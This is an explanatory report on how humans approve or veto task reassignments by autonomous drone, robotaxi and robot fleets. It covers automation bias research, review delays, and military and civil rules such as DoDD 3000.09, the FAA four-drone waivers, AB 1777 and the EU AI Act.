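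Perhaps professional pilots already feel responsible, so an extra demand from an experimenter changes little. Or perhaps careful pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case telling a careless operator that she is responsible wouldn't make her careful. Asking for a written reason for each approval would also take time during the search, whereas selected decisions could be reviewed afterwards.

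A review of an operator's decision to approve a new assignment needs better evidence than the operator's memory. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that were not there. An operator could sincerely report that she checked a drone's charge when the screen never showed it. The system should record what was on the screen and which pages she opened, so that a reviewer can tell what she could have known.

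Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because responsibility can spread across a group and possibly to the computer. The pairs Skitka studied did no worse than people working alone, which gives this suggestion little support. But if two operators share a fleet, it makes sense to name the one who decides on each proposal, since this takes no time.

### Explanations and stated uncertainty

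An explanation can help an operator find a mistake if it shows what the planner took into account. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from their commanders. A software agent called RoboLeader proposed route changes during the journey, and about a third of its proposals were wrong.

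One group saw only the proposals, a second also saw the agent's reasons, and a third saw the reasons and how old the information was. Giving reasons improved decisions and reduced automation bias, but adding the age of the information made decisions worse and increased the bias again. People may not have known how to weigh the age of the information, or had too much to read while they watched for threats.

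Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found a more favourable result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. For each mission, an agent offered two plans for sending several uncrewed vehicles and marked one as its first choice. That choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended, which is close to the problem of the forestry camp.

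Participants used three displays. The simplest gave the basic plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added predicted results and uncertainty. People chose better with each addition, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. Since the fullest display added predicted results and uncertainty together, the study can't isolate the benefit of showing uncertainty.

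In both experiments, some reasoning was better than none, but the effect of adding more differed. The tasks may explain why. Mercado's participants chose between plans they could compare side by side, while the convoy kept moving and its operators had other duties. For drone 4, a short explanation might state that the signal is the right size for a person, that the image is two minutes old, and that nobody has reported a camp nearby. The last item would prompt an operator who remembers the radio call to refuse.

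A stated probability has to be accurate to be useful. In Skitka's engine scenarios, people made good use of reliability figures, but the figures she gave them were true. If the planner reports 95% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, careful operators will accept more bad proposals than they would without the number. The software should also report uncertainty for each proposal, since an average over the whole season is a poor guide to one blurred image.

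### Deciding first, and the time checks take

Another remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before using AI advice, including asking them to decide first and making them wait for the advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so operators might look for ways around them.

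The scheduling times in the Lego experiment suggest that making a full decision for a fleet before seeing the planner's choice would be slow. It would be faster for the operator to judge only whether the heat image deserves a closer look. The screen could then reveal the planner's chosen drone only after she answers. She would contribute her judgement of the image without having to compare six batteries.

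Even a short check can cause long delays when requests form a queue. The table uses the same simple queue as before, with one operator who takes an average of 20 seconds per decision without the extra check.

| Extra checking time per decision | Mean total delay at 1.5 requests a minute | Mean total delay at one request every two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 24 s |
| 5 s | 67 s | 32 s |
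| 10 s | 120 s | 40 s |
| 20 s | Grows without limit | 60 s |

At the higher rate, a five-second check adds 27 seconds to the average delay. If each second of delay loses 0.5 points, the check loses about 13 points per request. When half the proposals are bad, perfect checking would gain only 10 points over accepting everything, so the check isn't worth making. At the lower rate, the same check adds about 8 seconds and loses 4 points, which leaves a clear benefit if the check catches most of the bad proposals.

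A search team that wants its operator to review new assignments carefully may first have to send the operator fewer requests, for example by giving the robots standing permission for brief diversions. An operator who receives one request every two minutes has time to ask whether anyone is camping beyond the ridge.

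## Who may retask fleets now in use

The hiker search team can choose which diversions the planner may make without a person's approval. An army, a police force or a robotaxi company has less choice, because governments set rules about who must be in charge of their robots. Hardly any of those rules mention retasking. A few restrict what a robot may switch to, but most only require that a person can step in.

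### What the US directive requires

The main American rule for weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply when a planner reassigns surveillance drones.

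For armed robots, the important question is who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, while an *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself.

Suppose an operator selects three enemy vehicles, A, B and C, and an armed drone heads for each. The enemy shoots down the drone heading for A, so the planner sends the drone that was heading for C to attack A instead. The system is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose A. If one of the drones notices and attacks a fourth vehicle that the operator didn't select, the system has acted as an autonomous weapon. An operator can also select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and let the drones divide it among themselves, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection.

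A Pentagon directive allows the department to build weapons that choose their own targets, but sets out which ones need extra review. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reports a widespread misperception, even inside the department, that the directive bans certain weapons. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

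These officials judge an autonomous weapon's design long before any mission. Once they approve the weapon, the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each new target.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They may target only equipment, and an operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive sets no specific time for the operator to intervene. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had ten seconds.

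### When the link is lost

Under the 2012 version of the directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, it could not select and engage targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 version omits the sentence that set this rule.

The omission matters less than it might seem, because a weapon designed to pick new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode. It therefore does not qualify as purely semi-autonomous and needs the senior review unless another exemption applies. Without a link, the drones in the example could continue towards A and B, and could probably swap them, but they couldn't add a fourth vehicle.

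The directive also requires every weapon it covers to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it has to break off.

### A directive under revision

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but officials were still revising the directive later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

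Human Rights Watch (2023) had already criticised the current version of the directive. It wants open reviews, few waivers, and a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It also notes that the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". That change has little effect, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the review process into law. The bill would also require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

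The draft's most useful provision for retasking may be its requirement to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. An investigator could use that record to tell whether a person or the planner had moved a weapon from one target to another. The committee finished the draft in June, and the final law could differ.

It is hard to know how closely weapons programmes follow existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which are separate from the directive. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor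 the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because an operator's power to intervene is of little use if nobody is monitoring the system.

### Who picks the target and who picks the drone

Public accounts of military swarms tend to be vague about who approves a change of task. In 2026 the British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran the programme with industry and tested two competing systems for uses including surveillance and reconnaissance. Dstl describes the robots as a group under collective control, but doesn't say whether an operator approved changes within the group.

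The Pentagon has been just as unspecific. On 19 November 2026 it announced progress on Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, quotes a Navy SEAL in the programme as saying the software puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". That could describe an operator who approves every reassignment or one who gives a single order and watches. The department has promised to publish the results of its industry competition once the competition ends.

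There is more detail about systems used in the war in Ukraine, mainly from *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted by The Straits Times. In most of these systems, a person picks the target and software handles some or all of the rest.

| System | Who picks the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Operator | Flies drones to an area, where they circle until told to strike |
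| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Operator, using a scout drone | Sends bomber drones to attack it |
| Nemyx (US) | Operator | Attacks in order of priority, and replaces a lost drone with another |
| V2U (Russia) | Not reported | Sends the second drone to the first target if the first drone misses |

Nemyx and V2U both retask drones during an attack. Each V2U drone has wings of a different colour, so that those behind can see which drones are ahead of them in the order of attack. A drone that loses sight of the one in front may take its place in the order too early, and the drones behind it may follow, so one drone's poor view can cause several to be retasked wrongly.

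In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) describe a similar split in a Ukrainian command centre. Software helps choose which drone is best placed to continue, based on its position, payload and chances of survival. The operator then confirms the target and decides whether to attack. They report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Both writers develop such systems, so they have an interest in presenting the technology as safely under human control.

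A US company, Shield AI, claims to have gone further. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* reports the company's account of a test in Oklahoma, in which one drone circled overhead as a radio relay for faster attack drones. The team loaded only a general mission plan before take-off. The company says its Hivemind software took in new information during the flight, changed the drones' courses and redistributed targets among them without a person intervening.

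Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't establish who chose the targets. The relay drone was also passing updated tasks and coordinates to the others, and a person on the ground may have chosen those. Redistributing a person's chosen targets among the drones would be much like what Nemyx does, but adding targets that nobody had chosen would be a much bigger step.

### Speed against control over targets

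The first military argument for letting machines reassign themselves is speed. A Ukrainian operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. Staffing is another reason, since even a small drone can need up to six people to fly and maintain it. And when the enemy jams the radio, a drone that needs permission to change tasks may never receive it.

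These are good arguments for letting software choose the drone. If the drone heading for vehicle A is shot down, an operator who has already decided to attack A has little to add about which other drone should replace it. The case for letting software choose a new target is weaker, because no person has judged whether that target is a tank, a tractor or an ambulance.

Ramos (2026), a veteran of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*. As his title suggests, people choose wrong targets even when no software is involved. Human approval therefore does not guarantee a correct target, but it does leave someone responsible for the choice.

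Jamming is a reason both for and against letting robots choose new targets without human approval, because it prevents people from approving a new target and from calling off a mistake. Fink and Westlake, who want NATO to adopt swarms quickly, concede that there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy can accelerate the consequences.

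One compromise is a form of standing permission, in which the operator approves a list of targets in order of priority before the drones leave and sets a time when the approval expires. The drones can then reassign themselves within the list even if they lose contact. They will miss any target that appears later, which an army might accept in a planned attack. Standing permission wouldn't work for defence against incoming missiles, because nobody can list those in advance.

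The expiry time matters because a target may stop being legitimate after the operator approves it. Suppose she approves a strike on a military truck, the first drone is lost, and its replacement arrives 15 minutes later. A bus may have parked beside the truck in the meantime, which would make the approval out of date even though the software changed only the drone.

International rules might have settled part of the question of who may retask a fleet, but at United Nations talks in Geneva in September 2026, the US and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed from a draft on autonomous weapons. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that one safeguard would have required a person to verify any target identified by AI before a strike. A person would then have had to approve any switch to a target the software had found, though software could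 still have chosen between drones. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Washington Post that weak rules could mean more harm to civilians and less accountability.

### One pilot and four drones

In civil aviation, the debate is more about how many aircraft one person may oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Las Vegas police assign one pilot to as many as four drones in September 2025. The New York Power Authority got a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more police and sheriffs' departments followed under a faster process. These details come from Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content by the company that makes the drones. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight", meaning that the pilot can't see the aircraft directly.)

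The pilot makes most retasking decisions in Skydio's examples. If a new emergency call arrives as another is ending, the pilot sends a second drone while the software flies the first one home. If a drone at an incident runs low on battery, the pilot can call another to relieve it. The pilot can also pause all the drones with one click, or make them descend when a low-flying aircraft comes near.

The software in effect has standing permission to end a task in a small class of emergencies. A drone with a low battery or a lost connection automatically returns to land, whether or not the pilot agrees.

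The FAA asks applicants how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without making flying less safe. Skydio says its software does most of the flying, but gives no figures for how quickly pilots respond when four drones are in the air. The limit is four drones whether they are patrolling pre-programmed routes, which together might produce one request an hour, or attending separate emergencies, where all four could need the pilot at once.

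These approvals are waivers, or exceptions to the FAA's ordinary rules. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a more permanent system, Part 108, under which companies could routinely fly beyond visual line of sight without waivers. The proposal relied heavily on automated flight, with a "flight coordinator" overseeing the aircraft and stepping in when necessary. It dealt mainly with flying safely near people and traffic, and left operators to decide how to divide the work among their drones.

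A NASA-sponsored working group is studying when a person has to intervene, which the four-drone limit does not specify. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes one subgroup that is developing large simulations to measure this. Companies could use the simulations to assess a fleet's safety before seeking FAA certification. Another subgroup is working on how remote crews should divide tasks and hand aircraft over to each other.

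The group wants to know how few people can safely oversee a given number of aircraft without having too much or too little to do. Its findings could inform later standards, but it doesn't make rules. ASTM International is drafting a technical standard for autonomy in aviation. The draft avoids rigid levels of automation and focuses on how autonomy changes the operator's job, much as critics of the ten-level scale would prefer.

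### Officials who can redirect robotaxis

California lets people outside a company redirect its fleet. Under AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, emergency officials can send a robotaxi company a *geofencing* message that marks an area on a map. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. These duties began in July 2026. The law also requires that emergency workers beside a car be able to speak to a remote human operator.

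A firefighter's power to order a company's cars out of an area is closer to retasking than most powers to intervene. The order can force a car to abandon its route, drop a pickup or take its passenger somewhere else, and it overrides the priorities in the company's planner. But the firefighter decides only where the cars may not be, so the company still chooses each car's route out and its next task.

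This division is sensible because the fire chief knows which streets the engines need, and the company knows where its cars are and who is in them. It can still go wrong if every car leaves by the same street or the official draws the area too large. The official also can't see whether a car is taking someone to hospital.

A geofence can't move a stuck car, so it would have done little for the robotaxis that stalled during San Francisco's blackout. At the hearing that followed, city officials still made clear that they expected Waymo to comply with emergency geofences, according to SFCTA.

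### Supervising robots at work

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers ground robots such as driverless carts and farm vehicles. Where relevant, a machine that moves autonomously must have a *supervisory function* that lets a person watch it remotely and receive alerts about danger. The machine must not be able to operate unless that function is active.

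The supervisory function may only let a supervisor stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position. It must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine is working, either directly or through a device such as a camera.

So the regulation's supervisor can't use that function to retask a robot. If a warehouse manager wants a cart to drop one delivery and collect another, the order has to come through the ordinary fleet software. This separation improves safety because someone responding to an alarm can't send a cart through an area full of people by choosing the wrong job. But it could also split authority between two people. The supervisor might stop a cart just as the planner assigns it an urgent delivery, and the regulation doesn't specify how the planner should respond. A well-designed planner would treat the stopped cart as unavailable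 and give the delivery to another cart.

### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is behaving unexpectedly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, and it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

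Students whom Skitka taught about automation bias still followed many wrong directives, so making operators aware of it is a modest aim. A company could warn about the bias in its training manual, give the operator an override button and still send her more proposals than she can check. The company could argue that this satisfies Article 14, though a regulator might reply that such oversight isn't effective.

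The article would not cover every planner. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses on the law's list, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Software that decides which of two carts collects a parcel might meet neither condition. The list does include software that allocates work to employees based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. If a scheduler used each worker's speed to divide jobs between robots and people, the law might therefore treat its decisions about the people as high-risk but not those about the robots.

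These duties aren't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use a planner to reassign armed drones without having to meet Article 14. If a civil rescue service used the same planner to search for flood victims, the exemption would not apply, but the service would still have to find out whether that use counted as high-risk.

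### Which rules reach the reassignment itself

Only two of these rules directly restrict what a robot may do next. The US directive limits a semi-autonomous weapon to targets that a person has selected, and AB 1777 lets officials bar robotaxis from certain areas.

| Rule | What it settles about a new assignment | What it requires of human control |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | A semi-autonomous weapon can't take a target that no operator selected | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
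| California's AB 1777 | Cars must leave or avoid the area that officials mark | Emergency workers can reach a remote operator |
| FAA four-drone approvals | Nothing beyond the limit of four aircraft | One pilot remains in charge |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Nothing | A supervisor can stop, start or make safe |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing | People can understand, override and stop the system |

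None of the five specifies whether a fleet's owner should use approval mode or veto mode for ordinary reassignments, or sets a minimum time for a veto. The two-minute limit in AB 1777 applies to how long a company may take to obey. It doesn't provide time for anyone to object.

If the hiker search took place under the four-drone approvals, the team would need at least two pilots for its six drones. One of them would be responsible for flying drone 4 safely over the ridge. The team would still have to decide whether the planner could send it there without asking.
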